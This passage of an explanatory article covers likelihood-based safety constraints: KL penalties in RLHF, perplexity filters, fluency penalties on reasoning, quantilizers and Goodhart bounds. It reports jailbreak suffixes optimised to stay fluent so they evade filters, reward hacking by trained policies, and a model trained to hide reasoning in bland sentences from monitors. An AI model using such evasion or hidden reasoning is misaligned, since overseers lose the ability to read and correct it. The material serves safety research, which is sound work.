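# Likelihood under a frozen reference model as a safety constraint

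## What it means to score text with a frozen model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions, decline dangerous requests or solve hard problems. Several safety measures for these systems rely on a second model, called the reference model, whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) no longer change. Developers use the reference model's probabilities to judge how normal a text is, and they penalise or block text whose probability is too low.

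These measures are all calculated from the same few sums. The best known is the KL penalty, which penalizes a model during training for drifting away from the reference model. Researchers have also proposed perplexity filters, which reject prompts that look like machine-made attacks, and fluency penalties, which are meant to keep models' messages and written reasoning in language people can read.

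### From tokens to perplexity

Models handle text as tokens: words, fragments of words, punctuation marks. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, in view of all the tokens before it. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers often use as a reference, spreads its probability over 50,257 tokens. Multiply the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur and the result is the likelihood of the text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write the model as ρ. Written out in full, the likelihood of a text of n tokens is then

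$$\rho(\text{text}) = \rho(x_1)\,\cdot\,\rho(x_2 \mid x_1)\,\cdot\,\rho(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2)\,\cdots\,\rho(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

Likelihoods get tiny very fast, so researchers usually report the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. They also divide by the number of tokens, since otherwise a long text would nearly always look stranger than a short one. Perplexity then undoes the logarithm. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, define it for a text of t tokens as

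$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left[-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right]$$

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A perplexity of 8 is equivalent to a uniform choice among eight tokens at every step.

If a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. Replacing the last token with one of probability 0.001 lowers the product to 1/16,000 and raises the perplexity to 11.2, about four times as high. The same token has little effect in a long text. Among 99 others that average 2.8, it raises the perplexity only to 3.0. One remedy is to score the text in short windows as well as whole. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) does this with windows of ten tokens. In a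 window of that size, where the other nine tokens also average 2.8, the improbable token raises the perplexity to about 5.

The score depends heavily on form and only loosely on meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example scored with GPT-2, in which "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" has 237, and "This film is goodd" has 1,045. Reversing the meaning less than doubles the perplexity, while a typo that leaves the meaning unchanged raises it almost eightfold. Alon and Kamfonas also found high perplexity for many harmless prompts, especially short ones with program code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages. But prompts that ended in a row of twenty exclamation marks scored below 18, presumably because a repeated token becomes very easy to predict.

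### Comparing two models

Perplexity is a property of one text under one model. KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) compares two models. One is the reference. The other is the policy, meaning the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. For a policy P and a reference Q, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the standard definition:

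$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \| Q) = \sum_{x} P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is the average, over outputs drawn from the policy, of the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference's. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The first answer contributes 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.53, and the second contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or −0.16, so the divergence is 0.37 nats. The order of the two models matters, since swapping them gives 0.51. Because the average runs over the policy's own outputs, the divergence stays fairly small even if the policy abandons an answer. A policy that always gives the first answer is only 0.69 nats from the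 reference.

A perplexity filter would miss this shift. Both answers are equally likely under the reference, so they get the same score and both pass, however often the policy gives each. The KL divergence reflects the change in frequency even though each answer is normal. A perplexity filter can also catch an output that barely affects the KL divergence. Suppose a policy copies the reference 99% of the time and otherwise writes a four-token string that has a probability of one in a million under the reference. That string has a perplexity of about 32, so a strict filter would catch it. The KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, less than a quarter of that for the harmless-looking 90/10 shift, because it is an average in which rare outputs weigh little, whereas a perplexity cap applies to each text separately.

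The two quantities do have a common part. As *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) points out, the KL divergence splits into a log-likelihood term and an entropy term:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \| Q) = -\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log Q] - H(P)$$

The first term is how improbable the policy's outputs are, on average, under the reference. This is log perplexity summed over the text. The second term, H(P), is the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its outputs. For the 90/10 policy, the KL is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. Penalising KL therefore penalises improbable text and rewards variety.

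### The penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method that made the KL penalty common. People compare several outputs for the same prompt and pick the best. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, so that it predicts with a score which output people would prefer, and then train the policy to earn high scores. The score is a proxy reward: it approximates what people want and is wrong in places. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, states the objective in its current form, with x for the prompt, y for the output and r for the reward model's score:

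$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \right]$$

The constant β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference model. The reference is often a copy of the model saved after training on example answers and before reinforcement learning began. In practice, the training code estimates the divergence at each token as the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. It applies the penalty token by token, while the reward is usually given once, at the end of the text.

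The penalty predates chatbots. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to a network that composed melodies one note at a time. The network had learned from data, but its tunes wandered and repeated notes too much. Rewarding it for obeying rules of music theory could help, but hand-written rewards of this kind are incomplete, and training on them alone would overwrite what the network had learned about real music. Jaques and colleagues therefore kept a fixed copy of the original network and trained the new one to maximise reward minus divergence from the copy. The idea came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a controller is penalised for departing from a prior way of acting. They also tried a simpler version that added only the copy's log-probability to the reward. The optimal policy for that version is deterministic, always choosing the same next note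 after a given opening, which the entropy term in the KL divergence prevents. The same method was also used to generate drug-like molecules.

Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, carried the penalty over to human preferences about language. They started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and asked people to choose the best of four outputs. Some tasks were to continue a passage from a book in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive way, others to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The policy's reward for each output was

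$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

They gave several reasons for the subtracted term. It works as an entropy bonus. It also keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are still valid, which Kwa and colleagues call the main purpose of the penalty in RLHF. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task's definition, because people judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) puts more emphasis on how the penalty preserves variety by preventing distribution collapse, in which a policy puts nearly all its probability on a few high-scoring outputs. With the penalty, the optimal policy is the reference model with its probabilities shifted towards high-reward outputs.

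For some runs, Ziegler and colleagues set a KL target and had the training code adjust β to meet it. The target was 6 nats for descriptive continuations and 10 for cheerful ones. At 10 nats, the policy gives its own outputs, on a geometric average, about 22,000 times the probability that the reference gives them, though over a continuation of 24 tokens this is only a factor of about 1.5 per token.

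They also showed that with no penalty, and an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward, the policy answered different passages with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% likely to be positive. Adding only an entropy bonus made the gibberish more varied but no more readable. So the likelihood term of the KL divergence is what keeps text readable, and a fluency penalty uses that same term.

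### Three uses side by side

| | KL penalty | Perplexity filter | Fluency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What receives the score | The policy's distribution of outputs, estimated from samples | One incoming prompt, whole or in windows | Each message or piece of reasoning the policy writes |
| Reference model | Usually the policy's own starting point | The guarded model itself, or an outside model such as GPT-2 | A language model that has learned from ordinary human text |
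| Who optimises against the score | The training process | A human attacker, often with an automatic prompt optimiser | The training process |
| Harm the score stands in for | Exploitation of the reward model's errors, and loss of fluency | Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer what it should refuse | Messages or reasoning that people cannot follow |

Jain and colleagues intended the filter for attacks in which an optimisation program appends a 20-token suffix to a forbidden request and alters the suffix over 500 steps until the model complies. These suffixes are usually gibberish, which makes perplexity an appealing way to detect them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter works well on such attacks and poorly on readable ones.

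An attacker can submit any text and needs only one success. In a training run, the designers write the penalty into the objective, and the policy changes only in ways that increase the reward after the penalty is subtracted. This difference narrows once the attacker knows about the filter. Jain and colleagues simulated this case by having the attack program optimize a weighted sum of two goals, the target's compliance and low perplexity, so the attacker was in effect applying a fluency penalty too.

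Fluency penalties for models began with agents that talk to each other. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) studied agents playing a translation game, where their only external reward was for communicating successfully. Their language drifted from ordinary usage. Adding a language model's log-likelihood to the reward reduced the drift somewhat but did not preserve the meaning of the words.

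Today the main text of concern is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer or action. OpenAI notes that these steps can give useful safety signals, because a monitor (a person or another model) can read them for signs of misbehaviour. But when training rewards only correct final answers, nothing in the reward favours legible reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) expects the risk of illegible reasoning to grow with the amount of such training. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases and stray foreign characters into their reasoning and then gave coherent answers.

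For a reasoning model, the KL penalty and the fluency penalty can be the same. The model's output is its chain of thought followed by its answer, so a KL penalty on the whole output covers the tokens of both. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) showed in *Preliminary investigation* (2026) that such a penalty is equivalent, in expectation, to an extra reward on every token of the reasoning. A developer may therefore be shaping the chain of thought without having written any reward for it. One reason to want this is to keep the reasoning legible. A developer who doesn't want it can apply the penalty to the answer alone.

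### What the score leaves out

In each of these uses, a probability stands in for something harder to measure, and it can fail in both directions. Misspelt questions and lines of code are harmless but get low probabilities. Jain and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English, so every one of those requests passed.

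Ziegler and colleagues accidentally produced an example of this during training. A bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed the policy toward the worst ratings while keeping it close to natural language. Their instructions had told people to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon wrote only fluent, sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

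Likelihood under the reference model is not a measure of honesty either. In the summarisation experiments, the unmodified GPT-2 was the reference, so its divergence was zero by definition. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 of its summaries from each of two datasets and found six of the 30 accurate in each case. The most accurate policy had moved away from the reference, towards copying whole sentences from the source. Ordinary wording can also serve as a code. In *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) trained a model to record an intermediate result in its choice among 18 bland opening sentences, which an uninformed reader would take for filler.

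A text's likelihood therefore doesn't establish whether it is harmful, safe or honest. How much protection does a likelihood constraint give when a training process or an attacker is working against the score?

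## What can be proved about staying close to the reference

The strongest guarantee comes from capping how much more likely any output may become. Write π for the policy and ρ for the reference model. If no single output is more than c times as likely under π as under ρ, then no set of outputs is either:

$$\pi(y) \le c\,\rho(y)\ \text{ for every output } y \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(E) \le c\,\rho(E)\ \text{ for every event } E$$

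An event is any set of outputs, such as all answers that contain a working recipe for a poison. Its probability is the sum of its outputs' probabilities. The policy gives each output at most c times the probability the reference gives it, so the same bound holds for the event. If the reference gives such an answer once in a million tries and c is 100, the policy gives one at most once in 10,000. The bound holds however strongly training optimises the reward, and nobody has to list the bad outputs in advance or even be able to recognise them. For any non-negative measure of harm, the policy's expected harm is also at most c times the reference's.

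A perplexity filter provides no such cap, because it ignores how often the policy gives an output that passes.

### Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed an agent around the ratio cap in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The agent, called a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution over actions, which might weight actions by how likely a human is to take them. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. It discards 90% of the probability and multiplies the rest by ten, so its expected cost is at most ten times that of the base distribution. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the factor is 100.

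Taylor also proved that quantilizers maximize expected utility under a worst-case limit on expected cost. Suppose all the designers know about the hidden costs of actions is that the base distribution incurs little cost on average. They want an agent whose expected cost is at most ten times as high, whatever the costs turn out to be. A single action might account for all of the cost, so the agent must give each action at most ten times its base probability. Within that limit, it maximizes expected utility by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as allowed and the rest none, which is what a 0.1-quantilizer does.

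For a language model there is an even simpler procedure. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the reference model, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post, calls this almost as good as a quantilizer. Its ratio cap is n, because the procedure can return an output only if it has drawn it, and the chance of drawing it at least once in n tries is at most n times the chance of drawing it in one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution. If F(y) is the probability that a fresh sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower, then

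$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^{-}(y)^n$$

They also show that ln n − (n−1)/n, which many papers had used as the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference, is only an upper bound. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69) nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits the designer's true goal into the reward the agent receives and an implicit part that the reward leaves out. Quantilization has the best worst-case guarantee of any strategy if the implicit part has an upper limit, so that the reward can overestimate an action badly but can underestimate it only so much. Without that limit the guarantee disappears, because the base distribution might contain great harms and great benefits that cancel on average, and selection could keep the harms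 and lose the benefits.

Carey also tried quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. In all three, an agent trained purely on the flawed reward scored high on that reward but did badly at the real task. Quantilizers did better than that agent in every task, but they clearly beat plain imitation only at making a one-legged robot hop, and only at the strictest setting. In pinball, the one task where the theory gave a guarantee, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks that only approximated the ideal distribution, so these results don't contradict the theorem, but they show that a good worst-case bound can come with little practical gain.

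Repeated decisions cause a different problem, which MIRI lists among the limits of the method. Suppose the reference buys or sells one share each minute with equal probability. A policy that at most doubles the probability of each trade can, over 20 minutes, make one particular sequence of trades certain, even though that sequence has a probability of about one in a million under the reference. A guarantee for a whole text therefore requires a cap on the probability ratio for the whole text, because a cap on each token is much weaker.

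### The guarantee from a KL budget

RLHF limits the average of the log ratio and leaves the largest ratio free. What does that imply for a bad event? Let the event have probability q under the reference and p under the policy. Sort all outputs into two bins, those in the event and those outside it. Merging outputs into bins can only lower the KL divergence, since it throws away information about how the two models differ. So the divergence between the full models is at least the divergence between the bins:

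$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \rho) \;\ge\; p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

For a given budget, the largest p that satisfies this inequality is the highest probability the event can have. A policy can reach this limit by scaling up the reference probabilities of all outputs in the event by one factor and scaling down those of all other outputs by another, so the KL budget alone cannot give a tighter bound.

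If an event has a probability of one in a million under the reference, a policy with a KL budget of 1 nat can raise that probability to about 9.5%, and one with 10 nats can raise it to about 76%. Budgets of this size are ordinary. Even the lower of Ziegler and colleagues' two targets, 6 nats, would allow 48%. Nothing suggests that their policies used the budget this way, but the KL figure alone doesn't rule it out.

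The table adds two other constraints and a much rarer event. The first constraint caps the ratio at e¹⁰, or about 22,026. The second uses the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of the ratio over the policy's outputs, minus one. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio instead. For the two bins, the chi-squared divergence equals (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)).

| Constraint | Highest probability of an event with reference probability one in a million | The same for one in a trillion |
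|---|---|---|
| KL budget of 1 nat | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| KL budget of 10 nats | 76% | 39% |
| Ratio cap of e¹⁰ | 2.2% | 1 in 45 million |
| Chi-squared budget of 10 | 0.3% | 1 in 316,000 |

If the event's probability under the reference drops from one in a million to one in a trillion, its maximum probability under the constraint falls by a factor of a million with the ratio cap, a thousand with the chi-squared budget, and only about two with a KL budget. Raising an event's probability from q to near-certainty requires a KL divergence of about ln(1/q) nats, which grows very slowly as q shrinks, from 13.8 nats at one in a million to 27.6 at one in a trillion.

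Budgets in different measures are not directly comparable, even when the number is the same. A chi-squared budget of 10 implies a KL divergence of at most ln 11, or 2.4 nats, so it is far stricter than a KL budget of 10. A ratio cap of e¹⁰ allows a chi-squared divergence of up to 22,025. Comparing two constraints requires working out how probable each allows the same event to be.

Best-of-n shows how much the choice of measure matters. With n = 100, the ratio cap limits the probability of the one-in-a-million event to 0.01%. The KL divergence of the same policy is at most 3.6 nats, and that bound alone would allow a probability of 31%.

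In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue for KL as a safety measure because it keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the reference, and keeps impossible outcomes impossible, since giving them any probability would make the divergence infinite. The claim about impossible outcomes is exact, but the one about unlikely outcomes holds only if the KL budget is small compared with ln(1/q), where q is the outcome's probability under the reference. KL still does better than some obvious alternatives, such as total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. A total variation budget of 0.05 lets a policy put 5% of its probability on something the reference would never do. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a budget only actions that maximise the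 reward gain probability, which is bad when the reward is wrong.

They also advise developers to count the total divergence over an episode. KL adds up across tokens, so a seemingly negligible 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a thousand tokens of reasoning.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

A penalty can give more than a budget of the same apparent size, because it determines which policy is best. For one prompt, the training objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference:

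$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/ρ(y)) + β ln Z. Put this in place of the reward and the reference cancels out of the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\rho) \;=\; \beta \ln Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second reaches its best value, zero, only when π equals π\*. So the optimal policy is the reference with each probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled.

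If the reward always lies between 0 and 1, no output can be more than exp(1/β) times as likely under π\* as under the reference. This is because exp(r/β) is at most exp(1/β), and Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference, is at least 1. With β = 0.1 this is the e¹⁰ cap from the table, and the one-in-a-million event stays at or below 2.2%, even if its reward is 1 and the reward for everything else is 0. If everything else scores 0.5, the event reaches only about 0.015%, because its probability depends on how far its reward exceeds the typical one.

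This protection depends heavily on β. At β = 0.05 the cap is 485 million, and the same event has a probability of 99.8% if its reward is 1 and the reward for everything else is 0. The protection also depends on the reward being bounded, because very large errors in an unbounded reward can outweigh any penalty.

The cap applies to π\*, which real training may not reach. The commenter who likened best-of-n to a quantilizer adds that PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common training algorithm for RLHF) seems to have difficulty reaching the best available trade-off between reward and KL. By the last equation, a policy whose penalised score is 0.1 below the maximum, with β = 0.1, is 1 nat away from π\*. By the two-bin inequality, an event with a probability of one in a million under π\* could have a probability of 9.5% under that policy. Best-of-n has an advantage because its cap follows from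 the sampling procedure and doesn't depend on training converging.

### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley argued in 2022 that the formula for π\* is Bayes' rule. In this view, the reference model is the prior, exp(reward/β) is the strength of the evidence, and π\* is the posterior. Training with a KL penalty is then variational inference, a way of approximating that posterior. For example, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, π\* is exactly the reference model conditioned on its output being inoffensive. They concluded that the penalty does more than stabilise training, because it makes the objective a sensible target for a model of text. They also liked that this view distinguishes choosing the wrong target distribution from approximating the right one badly.

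One critic objected that a system should usually pick the output that looks best given its beliefs, rather than a random one. If users want ten different drafts, the reward can ask for variety directly, and closeness to web text is a roundabout way to get it. On this view, the penalty is useful because it keeps the policy from changing too fast for the reward model or a human overseer to keep up. Other tools also do this. PPO already limits each update, and with suitable tuning, developers can leave the penalty out of the reward.

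Defenders of the Bayesian reading replied that this assumes good feedback. If people can never reliably reward truth on hard questions, staying close to existing text protects against optimising for their mistakes. And someone who wants a model that predicts rather than acts wants a conditioned version of the reference for its own sake.

The Bayesian reading also doesn't always match practice. Developers often use a much smaller β than conditioning calls for. At β = 0.1 the evidence counts ten times, so a text with a 50% chance of being inoffensive gets a weight of about 0.001 instead of 0.5. Many rewards don't correspond to a clear condition. For a reward model trained on ratings, the closest is "a rater would approve of this", which a text can meet by misleading the rater. So the Bayesian reading explains well where the formula comes from, but it adds no protection beyond the ratio cap.

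### The case for chi-squared

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is the wrong measure for the main job of the penalty, which is to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. Developers fit the reward model to outputs that the reference produced, so its average error is small on outputs of that kind. The policy produces other outputs. How much larger can its average error be? Write Δ(y) for the error on output y. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

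$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\Delta| = \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[\frac{\pi}{\rho}\,|\Delta|\right] \le \sqrt{1+D_{\chi^2}(\pi\|\rho)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[\Delta^2]}$$

The chi-squared divergence thus converts accuracy on the reference's outputs into accuracy on the policy's. KL does not. Suppose a reward model is exact except on one output in a million, which it overrates by 100 points. Its root-mean-square error under the reference is just 0.1. A policy with a chi-squared divergence of 10 can suffer an average error of about 0.3. A policy only 1 nat from the reference can put 9.5% of its probability on the overrated outputs, for an average error of 9.5. (Huang and colleagues define the divergence with an extra factor of ½, so a budget of 10 on their scale is 20 on the one used here.)

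Adding the chi-squared term also changes the shape of the optimal policy. Under a KL penalty alone, the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's grows exponentially with the reward, up to a cap of exp(R/β), where R is the highest possible reward. With the chi-squared term, large ratios grow only about linearly, and the cap falls to roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is 22,026 under the KL penalty alone and about 11, up to a constant factor, with the chi-squared term.

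Huang and colleagues turn this into a training method by changing one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the log ratio of policy to reference, and their method, χPO, uses the ratio plus its logarithm. They keep the logarithm, which comes from the KL penalty, because a pure chi-squared penalty can drive some probabilities to exactly zero, and the derivation fails in that case.

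One of their examples shows the difference. The reference gives a safe answer 50% of the time, two unusual answers 5% each, and a worthless one the remaining 40%. The safe answer is worth 0.5. One unusual answer is worth 1 and the other 0, and the learner can find out which only from the data. Ten comparisons contain 20 sampled answers, and there is about a 12% chance that none of them is unusual. The learner then has to guess. If it guesses wrong and β = 0.1, the KL-optimal policy puts 94% of its probability on the worthless unusual answer, while the policy with the mixed penalty puts 26% there and 72% on the safe answer. A larger β would help the KL policy in this case. But in a family of such examples, Huang and colleagues find that even with the best β for each method, DPO's shortfall shrinks exponentially more slowly as the amount of data grows.

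Their theorem says that χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the reference's outputs cover adequately, with a gap that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. It assumes several things:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between the two true rewards, and those rewards have a known maximum.
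- The answers that people compare come from the reference model itself.
- The network can represent the optimal policy under the mixed penalty.
- The rewards implied by the policies under consideration stay within a fixed range. Developers can enforce this by clipping.

The bound also assumes that the training problem is solved exactly, and it contains a factor of exp(2R), which is about 7 for a maximum reward of 1 and 485 million for a maximum of 10. "Reward" in the theorem means whatever explains people's choices, so if they prefer a flattering falsehood, the theorem guarantees that training will learn that preference efficiently. Even so, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites the argument for the measure in support of using a chi-squared budget when training reasoning models.

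### Two conditions on every guarantee

All of these bounds depend on q, the probability of harm under the reference, and none of them reduces it. If the reference produces a harmful output 1% of the time, a ratio cap of 100 gives an upper bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing. q also depends on the prompt. Instructions for a poison may be very rare in ordinary conversations but quite likely after a prompt written to elicit them, so a value of q measured on typical users is a poor guide to its value for attackers. Where the reference is meant to stand in for trusted people, q has to be small for the reference model itself, because the model only approximates those people.

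The other condition is that developers give up rare useful behaviour along with rare harmful behaviour, because the proofs don't distinguish between them. If the reference would write a correct proof once in a million attempts, best-of-100 finds it at most 0.01% of the time, and finding it half the time would take about 693,000 samples. MIRI accepts this trade, noting that agents which avoid extraordinary strategies reduce both the benefits and the risks of very capable systems. Cohen and colleagues concede that any KL constraint strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could limit superhuman ability, and they aim for performance that is "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman".

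If a proof has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model, training a model to produce it half the time requires a KL budget of at least 6.2 nats. That budget is also enough for the model to produce an equally rare harmful output half the time. A developer who sets a budget this way is assuming that the useful outputs are considerably more common under the reference than the dangerous ones.

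## Proved limits: wrong rewards, imperfect imitation, hidden information

Developers want a KL penalty to do more than bound the probability of a bad event. They also rely on it to make a flawed reward safe to optimise, to keep the policy's behaviour close to that of the people whose writing the reference model imitates, and to keep hidden messages out of the text. Likelihood constraints provably fail at each of these under certain assumptions, which real systems meet only in part.

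### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

The proxy reward U can be written as the true value V plus an error X. Kwa and colleagues proved that the effect of a KL penalty depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger among the reference model's outputs. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, while normally distributed quantities are light-tailed.

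If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get as much proxy reward as they like at almost no KL cost. To build one, pick a high threshold t, raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, and scale everything else down to make room. Outputs above the threshold are worth more than t each, so they add about c or more to the average reward. All outputs on the same side of the threshold get the same rescaling, so the two-bin formula gives the KL divergence exactly. If the reference scores above t with probability q, the divergence is at most

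$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{q}$$

With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the penalty shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. The gain stays at about c, which can be any number.

Suppose errors exceed x with probability 1/x³ under the reference model, true value is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and c is 100.

| Threshold | Probability of exceeding it under the reference | Under the policy | KL divergence in nats | Gain in proxy reward | Largest possible change in true value |
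|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 1% | 0.22 | 150 | 0.66 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.01% | 0.003 | 150 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0001% | 0.00004 | 150 | 0.009 |

The last column is small because a light-tailed quantity cannot move far under a small KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues call the outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The catastrophe is that true value stays at the reference model's level despite the optimisation. If true value is itself heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence no longer protects it.

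The theorem proves that such policies exist, not that training finds them. The policy in the middle row behaves like the reference in 9,999 outputs out of 10,000, so it would be hard to detect from its outputs. But a reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post presenting the result, pointed out that training would have to sample the rare outputs to learn from them, and that such huge rewards would stand out as outliers. The post had said that recognising such a policy from its actions was impossible, and its authors changed this to "difficult". They remained worried about future training methods whose rewards people cannot inspect.

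Kwa and colleagues think that a fixed KL target, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used, makes the problem more likely. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error in the reward, and how extreme those exploits are. More extreme exploits use up more of the KL budget. Once the reward is large, the policy loses least by using less of that budget on quality.

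In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang reach a similar result for a different kind of optimisation, keeping only the top-scoring fraction of options, as a quantilizer does. They show that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Their results suggest that when the proxy's overall correlation with the goal is 0.99, keeping less than about the top 14% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

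### Light tails help, but only with independence

With light tails, the same trick requires much more KL divergence. If errors exceed x with probability e⁻ˣ, a gain of c requires about c nats. With normally distributed errors, the same gain requires more nats as the threshold rises. The largest possible gain in a normally distributed reward is σ√(2D), where σ is the reward's standard deviation under the reference and D is the KL divergence. Ten nats therefore allow a gain of at most 4.5 standard deviations. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh and Nitsure, 2024) proves that this square-root limit holds for all rewards with tails as light as the normal distribution's, whatever the algorithm.

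*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that, under a penalty, the optimal policy π\* gains exactly β times the sum of its KL divergence from the reference ρ and the reference's KL divergence from it. This follows because the reward equals β ln(π\*/ρ) plus a constant, and the gain is the average reward under the policy minus the average under the reference.

These formulas give the proxy reward U, which is the sum of true value V and error X. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then true value grows without limit as the penalty gets weaker. When both are normally distributed, the optimal policy reweights outputs by exp(U/β) = exp(X/β) × exp(V/β), where β is the penalty weight. Because X and V are independent, the second factor raises V just as it would if there were no error. With a standard deviation of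 2 for true value and 1 for error, a 10-nat budget yields up to 10 points of proxy reward, of which 8 are true value.

They also simulated this by drawing up to 65,536 pairs of V and X and keeping the pair with the highest sum. With normal errors, true value rose steadily with the number of draws. With heavy-tailed errors, it usually rose at first and then fell, in most cases after between 100 and 1,000 draws.

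Independence between error and true value is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it holds in practice. A grader might be exact on very good and very bad answers but noisy on mediocre ones. In one of their examples, true value has a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when true value lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores still go almost entirely to mediocre answers with large positive errors. Under extreme selection, the average true value is therefore no higher than 1.

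Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out what happens when the true value and the error are normal but correlated. Under strong selection, each extra point of proxy reward brings this much true value:

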